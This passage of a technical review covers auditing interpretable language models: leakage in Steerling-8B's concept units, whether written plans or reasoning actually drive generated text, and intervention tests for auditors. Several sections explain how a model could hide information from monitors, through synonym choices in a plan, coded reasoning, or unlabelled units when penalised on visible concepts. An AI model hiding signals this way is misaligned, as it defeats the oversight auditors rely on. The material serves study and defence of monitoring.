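In mid-training, Madsen and colleagues stopped the language-modelling loss from adjusting the unlabelled units. When the residual is dropped, the loss can then improve the prediction only through the labelled units. They dropped the residual more often to make the concept units contribute more to each prediction, but this probably also increased the reward for putting unlabelled information into labelled units.

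Blocking every direct route would not prevent leakage either. The labelled units compute their values from the hidden state, which the loss always shapes. Information can therefore still leak through a text's distance from a unit's boundary, as in the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues.

### The independence penalty

Madsen and colleagues penalise the covariance between k and u to keep the unlabelled units from encoding the same information as the labelled ones. In mid-training they added a similar penalty on the covariance between k and the residual. The measured overlap between k and u fell by 19% in mid-training but nearly doubled after instruction tuning. They suggest that concepts are harder to predict in a conversation, where the assistant's text can differ a lot from the user's.

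A covariance penalty can miss non-linear copies, but Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is exactly what concept attribution needs, because the model adds its parts together and its output head is linear. The penalty is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same contribution twice, but it does not limit surplus information. Suppose the "legal text" unit also tracks who paid for the text. The penalty discourages the unlabelled units from carrying the same fact, but it does not discourage the "legal text" unit from carrying it. It could even leave the wrongly labelled unit as the main carrier of that fact.

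### Steering

Steering adds a concept's vector to the hidden states below the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues tested it on 72 random concepts, generating 128 tokens at a time. A language model then gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
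| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text read worse. Even after mid-training, the combined score for steering was slightly below the score for prompting the earlier model.

Before mid-training, the units for about a third of the concepts stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the concept's vector. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which included nothing like such an injection. A labelled concept has two separate sets of weights, one for detecting it in the hidden state and one for writing it to the output, so adding the writing vector to the hidden state need not trigger the detector. It can still change the text, because the whole hidden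 state reaches the output head through the residual. An auditor watching the unit could therefore see no activation while the text moved towards the concept.

Mid-training addressed this directly in four short phases, in which the researchers injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for switching on the matching unit and for producing words typical of the concept. In a trial run on 10 billion tokens, adding these phases raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. The same run without them also beat the pretrained model's concept score, so ordinary further training seems to have helped too.

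None of this shows that the units reveal what drives ordinary text. Steering changes whole hidden states, not just one concept's value, and training taught the units to respond to injected vectors whether or not the text contained the concept. To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues push the hidden states away from it and then lower the logits of every token its vector promotes, which is a much larger intervention than setting its unit to zero. This can keep the concept's words out of a text even if the concept's unit had little to do with producing them.

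### Naming the unlabelled concepts

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names the unlabelled units after training, by listing the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and looking for a theme. The company found units for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken text encoding.

Most labelled concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's own representations, while most unlabelled ones scored between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model that examined the top tokens and the names rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10. These ratings are weaker evidence, because the language model judged each name against the same tokens the name was based on.

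The larger problem for an audit is that such a name describes only how the unit affects the output. A unit that promotes "colour" and "centre" can accurately be named "British spelling", but it might activate because the prompt mentions London or contains a particular customer's name. The top tokens would be the same in both cases. To find out what information the unit passes on, an auditor would also have to collect the texts that activate it.

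### A failure of the label

Madsen and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of the label, not of the attribution. In their example, a unit named "sports" also encodes gender. The attribution correctly predicts how editing the unit will change the output, but the name describes only part of what the unit encodes. This distinction matches the one between control and disclosure. The prediction holds only if the residual stays fixed during the edit, because recomputing the residual would cancel the edit.

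Steerling-8B's makers write that their guarantee covers specific questions about attribution and that they do not claim the whole model is understandable to people. In a summary for the general public, Madsen and colleagues call it "not a fully transparent model". An audit showing that the model lacks full transparency would therefore not refute their claims.

It is fairer to ask whether they measure the failure they define. None of the four metrics does:

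- Concept loss measures detection. Its value of 0.002 looks tiny, but almost all concepts are absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels and all concepts were equally common, a detector that ignored the text would score about 0.0027. The AUC of 96.2% in the announcement is better evidence that the units work, but a unit can detect its own concept very well and still carry others.
- Independence loss compares labelled units with unlabelled ones, so it misses anything that only the labelled units carry.
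- Concept contribution counts surplus information in a labelled unit as part of the concept.
- Label alignment is a language model's rating of how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name. The "sports" unit could promote perfect sports words and still respond to gender.

Madsen and colleagues found that all four metrics improved as they trained models with more computation. They conclude that, by these measures, models become easier to understand as they grow. Leakage could have grown at the same time without affecting any of the four metrics, so the finding does not extend to it.

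The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues would come closest to filling the gap. For Steerling-8B, the test could go like this:

1. Choose a property that the labels should not reveal, such as whether the prompt says that a restaurant's owner is paying for the review.
2. Have people relabel a sample of chunks. Atlas misses some concepts, and a unit that correctly detects one of those would otherwise look leaky.
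3. Train one classifier to predict the property from the labels alone, and another to predict it from the labels and the values of the labelled units.
4. Compare them on new texts. If the second classifier does clearly better, the units carry information about the property that the labels leave out.

To see whether the model uses that information, the auditor can leave out the residual and replace the value of each active labelled unit with that concept's average value. If the predictions change, the model uses the differences between individual values. The auditor would then have to check whether those differences reflect the concept itself, such as how much legal wording the text contains, or something unrelated.

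### The objection to training on concept labels

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. It calls the loss that ties units to labels an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signal people use to inspect it. The model might then look interpretable even though the displayed concepts do not affect its decisions.

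The technique is dangerous mainly when training rewards a model for passing an inspection, because the model can then earn the reward by hiding the evidence as well as by behaving properly. Guide Labs built its list of concepts before training the model, and the concept loss rewards the "legal text" unit for detecting legal text whether or not anyone wants legal text, so the loss gives no reward for keeping the unit inactive when legal text is present. Without such labels, people would have to guess every unit's meaning after training, as they now do for the unlabelled ones.

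The worry about causal effect is better founded, though for a different reason. In normal use, the residual ensures that the output head receives the full hidden state whatever values the labelled units take, and this would be true even if nobody had trained those units on labels. Without the residual, the labelled units do affect the output, by amounts that can be computed.

The objection would apply fully if models were rewarded according to the concepts they use to reach a decision, as Madsen and colleagues propose for the future. Suppose a lending model lost reward whenever its "neighbourhood" unit was active. It could learn to ignore the neighbourhood, or it could learn to move that information into an unlabelled unit, the residual or the exact value of "stable income". An auditor reading the labels would see the same thing in both cases.

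## What a plan can carry and what reaches the text without it

A written plan may leak information in the same two ways as a concept layer, though it seems easier to inspect because anyone can read all of it. The prompt may affect the text without going through the plan, and the plan may carry more than its plain meaning.

### The prompt is a bypass

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe the usual design in two steps. With x as the prompt, z as the plan and y as the finished text, a planner draws z from p(z|x). A generator then draws y, one token at a time, from

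p(y|z,x) = p(y₁|z,x) × p(y₂|y₁,z,x) × …

The generator receives the prompt x as well as the plan z, so the prompt can affect the text without going through the plan. Suppose half of all prompts mention that the restaurant's owner is paying for the review. The planner writes "praise the decorations, complain about the staff, end politely" either way, but the generator recommends the wine if and only if the prompt mentions the payment. The plan then gives 0 bits of information about whether the text recommends the wine, and the prompt gives 1 bit beyond what the plan gives.

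It makes sense for designers to supply the prompt, because a short plan leaves out the restaurant's name, the dishes and the length the user asked for, much as an incomplete concept set leaves out information the prediction needs. Wyatt and colleagues list several ways to deliver the plan, such as adding special tokens before the text, letting the generator attend to the plan, or feeding a plan vector into every layer. These methods may change how strongly the plan influences the text, but all of them keep the direct arrow from the prompt to the text.

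### A generator that receives only the plan

A stricter design draws the text y from the plan z alone, using p(y|z). The prompt x can then influence the text only through the plan, so X → Z → Y is a Markov chain and the data processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

If one language model writes both the plan and the text, it has to process the plan's words again from scratch after the prompt is deleted from its context. While the model writes the plan, attention copies information from the prompt into the hidden states of the plan's tokens. A generator that reused those states could respond to the payment even though the plan never mentions it.

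In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind in which written reasoning serves as the plan. The model receives a question and writes its reasoning within a fixed token limit. It then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone.

Training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. The reward is

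ln p(right answer | new reasoning) − ln p(right answer | original reasoning),

where the frozen copy supplies the second term. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 after the new reasoning and 0.2 after the original reasoning, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for each question, and training favours the ones that earn more than the others.

Viteri and colleagues trained a second version the same way but let it use the question when it answered. The table shows the accuracy of both versions.

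| Task | Reasoning limit (tokens) | Before training | Reasoning and question | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 100 | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 50 | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 150 | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 50 | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 150 | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

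The gains over the untrained model look larger than they are. That model scored 21.4% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so its score is a poor measure of what it could do when given the question. Comparing the two trained versions is more useful. Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 points on MMLU. On GSM8K, the training method probably explains most of the gap, because a simpler variant of the training reached 62.2%.

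The restricted model relies on the reasoning. When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning, that model lost an average of 9 points more accuracy than the version with the question. Some of this difference follows from the design, since the other version could still use the question.

The design closes the bypass with a modest loss of performance on most of these tasks, but the reasoning might still carry information beyond what its words mean. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle hide the answer in an artificial code. To prevent this, they rely partly on a penalty for reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to write. The penalty discourages gibberish but has little effect on the choice between two ordinary synonyms.

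Suppose the original model would write "sum" or "total" with equal probability, and the trained model always writes "total" when the answer is yes. The divergence from the original model is ln 2, or 0.69, which a penalty weight of 0.1 reduces to a penalty of 0.069. If the generator would otherwise have to guess between yes and no, this word choice raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.69, ten times the penalty. The comparison is rough because training also rescales the rewards.

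A better reason to expect plain wording is that the model can earn the same reward by writing "the answer is yes", so it gains nothing from hiding the answer. Penalising certain statements in the reasoning would give the model an incentive to hide them, as with rewards based on a model's concepts.

Viteri and colleagues also tested whether other models could use the reasoning. As training progressed, reasoning written by Llama 3.1 8B made the right answers to GSM8K problems more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2 as well. GPT-2 is a small, old model that should be unable to decode a sophisticated code, so this result is good evidence that the useful part of the reasoning is ordinary language. But if the reasoning ends with the answer, GPT-2 only has to copy it, and the test provides little evidence about the rest of the text.

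Even plainly worded reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Viteri and colleagues write that their design makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer but does not guarantee that it matches the model's internal computation. The model might work out the answer while it reads the question and then write a justification. They consider this unlikely because their models cannot reliably solve these problems without writing out steps.

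That argument gets weaker as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do this only for problems that take those students about 6 minutes at most.

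### How much the wording of a plan can hold

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the vocabulary size of Llama-3.1-70B as 128,256, so each token can hold up to about 17 bits. In an illustrative case, a plan has 40 tokens and its only purpose is to choose one of 100 topics. The plan can hold up to about 40 × 17 = 680 bits, but the choice needs only about 6.6, which leaves more than 670 for other information.

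A plan that used all 680 bits would be a random string of tokens, which a reader would notice. Ordinary text carries far fewer bits because grammar and context make most tokens fairly predictable. At 2 bits per token, the plan would hold 80 bits, still twelve times the number needed to specify the topic.

A good plan legitimately uses much of that capacity to specify tone, order and emphasis, all of which a reader can see. The rest comes from choices that don't change the meaning. If a plan has five places where either of two synonyms would do, it has 32 versions with the same meaning, and the choice between them can carry 5 bits. One bit is enough to convey whether the owner is paying. The planner might write "praise the decor" for paid reviews and "praise the decorations" for the others. A reader would see nothing wrong with either plan, but the generator might have learned to go easier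 on the staff after "decor".

Soft concept scores have the same problem. A strict design doesn't remove it and can make it worse, as with concept layers, because unstated information then has no other route to the text.

### What comes from the prompt and what comes from chance

Plans have room for surplus information, but they are too small to determine a long text. A text of 400 tokens at 2 bits per token holds about 800 bits. Even a plan that used its full 680 bits could not determine every word, and a plan with 80 bits would determine about a tenth of the text's information. Two reviews written from the same plan will therefore differ, and an auditor has to find out why.

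Most language models choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. What remains uncertain about the text once the plan is known therefore has two parts:

H(Y|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + H(Y|X,Z).

The first term on the right is what the prompt contributes beyond the plan. The second is the uncertainty that remains when both are known, which comes from random sampling.

To continue the example, suppose the plan accounts for 80 of the text's 800 bits. Of the other 720, the prompt might supply 120 and sampling 600. Only the prompt's 120 bits bypassed the plan. The 600 bits from sampling affect which words appear but contain no information about the prompt, so they can't reveal or conceal that the owner paid. In the strict design, all 720 bits come from sampling. If a model always picks the most likely token, sampling contributes nothing, and any difference between two texts with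 the same plan must come from their prompts.

An auditor therefore shouldn't treat unplanned wording as evidence of leakage. If a plan doesn't specify whether a review calls the soup "tasty" or "delicious" and the choice is random, no information has bypassed the plan. Random differences average out over many texts, whereas the prompt's influence persists. If paid reviews recommend the wine more often than unpaid ones with the same plan, chance becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of reviews grows.

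The size of the prompt's share doesn't show whether the information in it matters. Most of the 120 bits might specify the restaurant's name and the list of dishes, with one bit for the payment.

### Plans without words

Some plans take forms other than sentences. Wyatt and colleagues distinguish symbolic plans, which have a defined structure, from latent plans, which the system learns for itself. In one symbolic system, PlanGen, the planner chooses which facts from a table to mention and in what order, and the generator turns them into sentences. People fixed the meaning of each item in the plan before training. But symbolic systems need structured input and a separate scheme for each kind of task.

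Learned plans avoid this, but people have to work out what they mean afterwards. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) gives an early example, built to speed up translation. During training, one network compresses the correct translation into a short sequence of codes, and a second learns to predict those codes from the source sentence. A third produces the translation from both the codes and the source sentence. The codes have no labels. As usual, information from the source sentence can also reach the translation without passing through the codes.

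A later system described by Wyatt and colleagues groups sentences by their numerical representations and treats each group as a "writing action". A planner chooses the next action, and small added modules feed it into a language model. Someone could make the actions readable by looking through the sentences in each group and giving the group a name, for example "complains about the service".

The name would summarize what the sentences in a group have in common, but they may also share features that the name leaves out. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that each choice carries up to 10 bits. Two of the groups contain complaints about service, one mostly from independent reviews and the other mostly from paid reviews with softer wording. The same name fits both. An auditor who reads only the names can't tell the two groups apart, but the generator receives a different code for each and can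 write differently.

Other systems, such as PLANNER, use a vector as the plan. PLANNER represents a whole paragraph as a vector and generates the text from it. Like a soft concept, a vector has no fixed limit on the information it can hold, and any description of it in words is an interpretation. Wyatt and colleagues list the opacity of latent plans among the main weaknesses of these methods. Bing and Shao's review codes varied more between reviews with the same labels than between labels, which shows how much a description can leave out.

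An auditor should ask whether people assigned meanings to the plan's items before or after training the model. If they defined the items first and trained the model to use them, the labels at least describe what the designers intended. If they labeled the model's codes after training, the labels are hypotheses about what the codes mean, and their accuracy needs a separate test.

### Plans that the generator ignores

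A plan can also fail in the opposite way, by having no effect on the text. This problem is well known from older models that learn a code z for each text. Their training maximises

average ln p(y|z) − KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards codes that help the generator predict the text. The second penalizes the information in the code, measured by how much q(z|y), the distribution of codes for a particular text, differs from p(z), a fixed or learned distribution that does not depend on the text.

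The penalty for putting information in the code is at least as large as the average benefit to an ideal generator. For example, encoding one bit about a review's sentiment adds a penalty of at least one bit and improves prediction of the text by at most one bit. A generator that already predicts each word well from the words before it therefore gains nothing overall by using the code, and may learn to ignore it. *Latent Variable Model for Multi-modal Translation* (2018) calls this a common issue with strong decoders (the part that writes the text) and notes that the code then serves mostly as a source of randomness.

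A standard remedy, called free bits, penalizes the information in the code only above a set allowance. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) writes the penalty as max(KL, ε), where ε is the allowance. A code with a KL below ε gets the same penalty as an empty one, so training no longer pushes the KL towards zero. The designer can give each number in the code its own allowance or set one for the whole code. With a shared allowance, a few numbers usually carry most of the information. Another remedy is to use a less flexible generator, which relies more on the code.

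*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) makes the adjustment gradual. It multiplies the penalty by a weight, raises the weight when the code carries well over the target amount of information, and lowers it when the code carries less than the target.

The translation paper tested five allowances and measured quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Scores stayed between 38.1 and 38.4 for allowances of up to 4 bits. At 8 bits the average fell to 35.7, and the spread between runs grew from at most 0.4 to 3.1.

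The best average with free bits was only 0.1 points above the result without them, which is less than the spread between runs. The paper calls this a slight improvement, but a fairer reading is that a small allowance did no harm and a large one made the results worse and less stable. Translation quality also doesn't measure whether anyone could interpret the code. Free bits allow a code to carry information but don't determine what that information is about, so the code can carry something that the name it is later given doesn't describe.

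Written plans don't usually have such a penalty, but a generator can still ignore them because it also receives the prompt. In that case, for a given prompt x, the distribution of the text y, p(y|z,x), is the same for every plan z. The finished text may match the plan anyway. If a user asks for a polite review that complains about the staff, the planner will probably write "complain about the staff, end politely", and a generator that ignored the plan would probably do both. Because the prompt influences both the plan and the text, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan influenced the text.

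Collecting more examples may not show whether the generator uses the plan. If the planner always writes the same plan for a given prompt, I(Z;Y|X) is zero either way. Someone has to change the plan and see whether the text changes.

### Words prepared in hidden states

A generator may also prepare what it will write without putting any of it into the plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit if the model outputs the plan and implicit if the plan exists only in hidden activations. They look for an early representation of a later word and for an effect of that representation on the words in between.

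Rhyming couplets suit this research because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word that appeared much earlier. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they computed the average difference between the hidden states of first lines with those endings. They added a multiple of this difference to the hidden state at a single token near the end of a new first line.

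In one example, Gemma2 9B normally followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. In most models, the altered rhyme appeared about as often as the natural rhyme did without any change.

To check that the earlier words led towards the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The method also worked on questions with a one-noun answer, where shifting the hidden state towards a noun such as "heart" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often before they reached the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among language models and present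 from 1 billion parameters upwards.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) had reached a more limited conclusion with a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They split the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, into separate features. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a particular later word and suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word. If suppressing the feature had an effect only immediately before the later word, they called it improvisation.

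They applied the test to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and neither in the other 36. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature already promoted the "1" that would later select that element. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

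Nainani and colleagues found no planning in Gemma-2-2B on a couplet for which earlier researchers had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the rhyme in advance. Gemma seemed to choose its rhyme, "habit", only at the last moment. Maar and colleagues reached a different result partly because they looked for any representation of a rhyme's sound, while Nainani and colleagues required a feature for one specific word. The feature-based method can also miss a plan that its features don't capture.

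Ma and Rui separated what a hidden state contains from what the model uses, in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. First they trained linear classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, before the second line. The largest model in each family encoded clear information about the rhyme there, more than at the next position. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy between the two positions grew from 11 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

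They then swapped hidden states between two runs. For example, they took the state from a first line ending in "fear", put it into a run whose first line ended in "fright", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they swapped every layer's state at one position.

| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
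|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break, and five attention heads carried most of it there from the last word before the break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also encoded the rhyme at the line break, but swapping it had almost no effect because they kept using the word that needed a rhyme. Maar and colleagues likewise found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines, so their percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to explain.

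For an audit, a swap at the last word is less worrying than one at the line break, because the last word is visible and any reader of a couplet expects the next line to rhyme with it. In Gemma-3-27B, the state at the line break is closer to a hidden plan because the model has moved the information there before writing the next line, though the information still came from a visible word.

Rhyming also requires unusual foresight. For comparison, Ma and Rui tried to predict tokens of ordinary text from earlier hidden states. Their classifiers did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on how common each token is. This doesn't rule out that the model prepares a topic or an attitude, which many different words could express.

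Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then estimated mutual information by counting how often codes from before the output occurred together with codes from later in the text. This method doesn't depend on predicting exact words. The models prepared further ahead when the task required it, and barely beyond the next token when local grammar was enough. Their hidden states also contained information about correct continuations that they didn't go on to write. Because the codes are coarse, the estimates are useful only for comparing cases. Shared information also doesn't prove that the model uses it.

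These studies matter for explicit plans because a model can write "complain about the staff, end politely" while its hidden states already make it more likely to recommend the wine. If the generator can attend to those states, they influence the text without passing through the plan. A strict design discards them and computes new ones from the plan's words. The new states may also encode later words in advance, but that information can come only from the plan or from chance.

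## Testing whether a plan accounts for the text

An auditor can test whether a plan accounts for a text by changing the plan or the prompt and observing the effect on the text. Lanham and colleagues introduced such tests for written reasoning in 2023. Four changes are useful for testing plans.

| Test | If the text changes | If the text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan, change the prompt | Information from the prompt bypasses the plan | No sign of a bypass for the facts the auditor changed |
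| Keep the prompt, replace the plan | The plan influences the text | The generator ignores the plan, or cannot carry it out |
| Keep the prompt, reword the plan | The wording may carry surplus information | No sign that the generator depends on the exact wording |
| Keep the prompt, remove the plan | The generator uses the plan, or needs some text in its place | The prompt alone is enough |

### How to run the tests

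To test for a bypass, the auditor writes two prompts that differ in a single fact, such as whether the restaurant's owner is paying for the review. The generator writes many reviews for each prompt, with the same plan following both. If it recommends the wine more often after the paid prompt, information about the payment has bypassed the plan. Changing the whole prompt would be less informative because it would also change details that a short plan isn't expected to contain, such as the restaurant's name and dishes. As in the strict design, the model must process the plan's words again for each prompt rather than reuse saved hidden states.

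To test whether the plan influences the review, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed and changes the plan from "praise the decorations, complain about the staff" to "complain about the decorations, praise the staff". The auditor then counts how often the review changes and how often it changes in the way the new plan specifies, because a generator can be sensitive to a plan without following it.

Rewording tests whether the generator responds to something other than the plan's meaning. In the earlier example, the planner wrote "decor" for paid reviews and "decorations" for the others. Rewriting both as "furnishings" removes that difference. The auditor can also run a test without rewriting, by collecting plans for paid and unpaid reviews that readers judge to have the same meaning and giving them all to the generator with the same unpaid prompt. If plans from paid prompts produce reviews that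 are gentler on the staff, the plans' wording conveys information about payment.

Removing the plan is the least informative test on its own. The text may change because the generator never learned to work without a plan, or because the plan's tokens allowed extra computation before the generator started writing. Replacing the plan with irrelevant text of the same length helps separate these explanations. If this restores the original output, the plan's content did not matter.

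### Controls

Because the model samples its words at random, the auditor has to generate text repeatedly under every condition, including the unchanged one. Suppose 6 of 10 reviews recommend the wine after the paid prompt and 4 of 10 after the unpaid one. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. If the counts were 60 and 40 out of 100, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred tries.

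Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plan to Action* how much repeating runs can change a result. They studied language models that fix reported software bugs, normally by following a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and check the result. Without the plan, four models fixed a total of 96 bugs that they had failed to fix with it, but only 31 of these cases held up when the researchers repeated the runs.

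Any edit can also change a model's answer, whatever the edit means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. They recommend comparing each edit with a harmless rewording that changes a similar share of the tokens. For the restaurant review, the auditor could compare adding the payment with adding an equally long remark about the weather.

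Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is the same but the model has responded to the edit. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the full probabilities, such as the KL divergence, were far better at detecting real effects. For a text y written from prompt x and plan z, the auditor can compute

log₂ p(y|x,z) − log₂ p(y|x′,z),

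where x′ is the changed prompt. The average over many such texts is the KL divergence in bits.

Replacement plans should be ones the model could have written. An ungrammatical or unrelated plan may disrupt the generator's output just because it is unfamiliar. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) warns that removing reasoning or substituting random text may take some models further from their training data than others. The easiest source of realistic replacements is the planner, which can write several plans for the same prompt or a similar one.

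Reworded text needs to be checked for changes in meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 reworded questions, 13 of which contained different numbers from the original. A rewording can also solve part of the problem for the model. In one case, "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" became "the remaining 3". A second checker helps. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a second language model rejected 1% to 2% of the rewordings that the first had accepted.

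A rewording can keep the meaning of a text and still change how often it expresses doubt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, and rewording lowered accuracy most consistently. They compared 100 rewordings with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. But the rewording also removed many expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the reworded text and 8% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models then wrote less than before, three of them about 60% less. This explains the lost accuracy without assuming a hidden code. The comparison with other edits is also uneven, because rewording changed all the reasoning up to that point while the others changed only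 the latest step.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that either result of a rewording test is ambiguous. Performance may fall because the rewording lost some of the meaning, or hold up because it preserved the hidden signal. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) adds that a weak rewriting model may miss important content, while a strong one might cooperate with the model under test. Swapping plans that readers judge equivalent avoids the need for a rewriting model but depends on the readers' judgement.

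### Estimating the bypass in bits

The tests can reveal a bypass, but they don't show how much information it carries in total. To estimate that, an auditor can compare how well different writers predict the same texts. Each token's score in bits is −log₂ of its probability, and a text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A token with a probability of 1/4 scores 2 bits.

The test compares three models, each of which receives the words already written. The generator also receives the plan and the prompt. A second model, trained to predict the texts, also receives the plan but not the prompt. A third, trained on the same texts, receives neither the plan nor the prompt. The figures below are illustrative.

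| What the writer receives | Bits per token | Bits for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan nor prompt | 3.1 | 1,240 |
| Plan alone | 2.3 | 920 |
| Plan and prompt | 2.0 | 800 |

The plan accounts for 1,240 − 920 = 320 bits, which estimates I(Y;Z). The prompt adds 920 − 800 = 120 bits, which estimates the bypass, I(X;Y|Z). The remaining 800 bits come from random sampling. The plan and prompt together supply 440 bits, about 27% of which bypass the plan.

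As with the conditional leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues, whatever the plan-only writer failed to learn raises the bypass estimate, and whatever the writer with both inputs failed to learn lowers it. If the texts come from the generator itself and the auditor uses its actual sampling probabilities, only the first error remains, so the estimate is too high on average. Suppose a perfect plan-only writer would need 2.1 bits per token instead of 2.3. The plan would then account for 400 bits rather than 320, and the bypass for 40 rather than 120. A low estimate is therefore more reliable than a high one. With texts by human authors, both writers are imperfect, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Separately, an imperfect writer with neither input makes the plan's share look too large.

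The ordinary generator would write poorly from the plan alone, because it never learned to work without the prompt. A better approach is to train a copy of it on pairs of plans and texts, then test the copy on new pairs. If more training examples still lower the copy's loss on the new pairs, the estimate of how much information bypasses the plan is still too high.

For a single suspected fact, the auditor can avoid training another model. Suppose two prompts differ only in whether the owner is paying, and both are equally likely given the plan. The best plan-only probability is then the average of the two:

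p(y|z) = ½ p(y|paid,z) + ½ p(y|unpaid,z).

If a review written from the paid prompt takes 800 bits to encode with that prompt and 806 with the unpaid one, it takes about 800.98 bits when the two probabilities are averaged. The difference between 800.98 and 800 means the review carries 0.98 bits of information about the payment, close to the maximum of 1. Averaging this difference over many reviews from both prompts estimates how much information about the payment bypasses the plan.

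The 320 bits do not prove that the plan influenced the text, because the prompt shapes both. A fourth writer, trained on the prompt alone, shows whether the plan adds information beyond the prompt. If this writer also needs only 2.0 bits per token, the plan adds none, and only replacing the plan can show whether the generator uses it.

### When part of a plan never reaches the generator

A reader can also overestimate a plan's influence because the generator never receives all of it. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in image generation. In one of the paper's three systems, the language model Qwen3-8B writes a plan for a picture and the image generator SDXL draws it. SDXL's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, but the plans had a median length of 117 tokens, and 93% exceeded the limit.

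When the researchers cut the plans to fit the limit, 272 of 286 images were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. Readers of the full plans therefore saw details that could not affect the picture. Telling the planner about the limit shortened its plans to 47 tokens and raised their benefit from 0.18 to 0.28 points on a 0-to-2 scale of how well the picture matched its subject.

Xu and colleagues also moved sentences to the end of a plan without changing them, so any loss of effect must have come from their position. SDXL drew an object in the specified colour 67% of the time when the colour came early, 20% when it came after 71 words of general remarks, and 22% without any instruction. BAGEL, a generator that accepts longer plans, used the specified colour 80% of the time when it came early and 95% when it came late.

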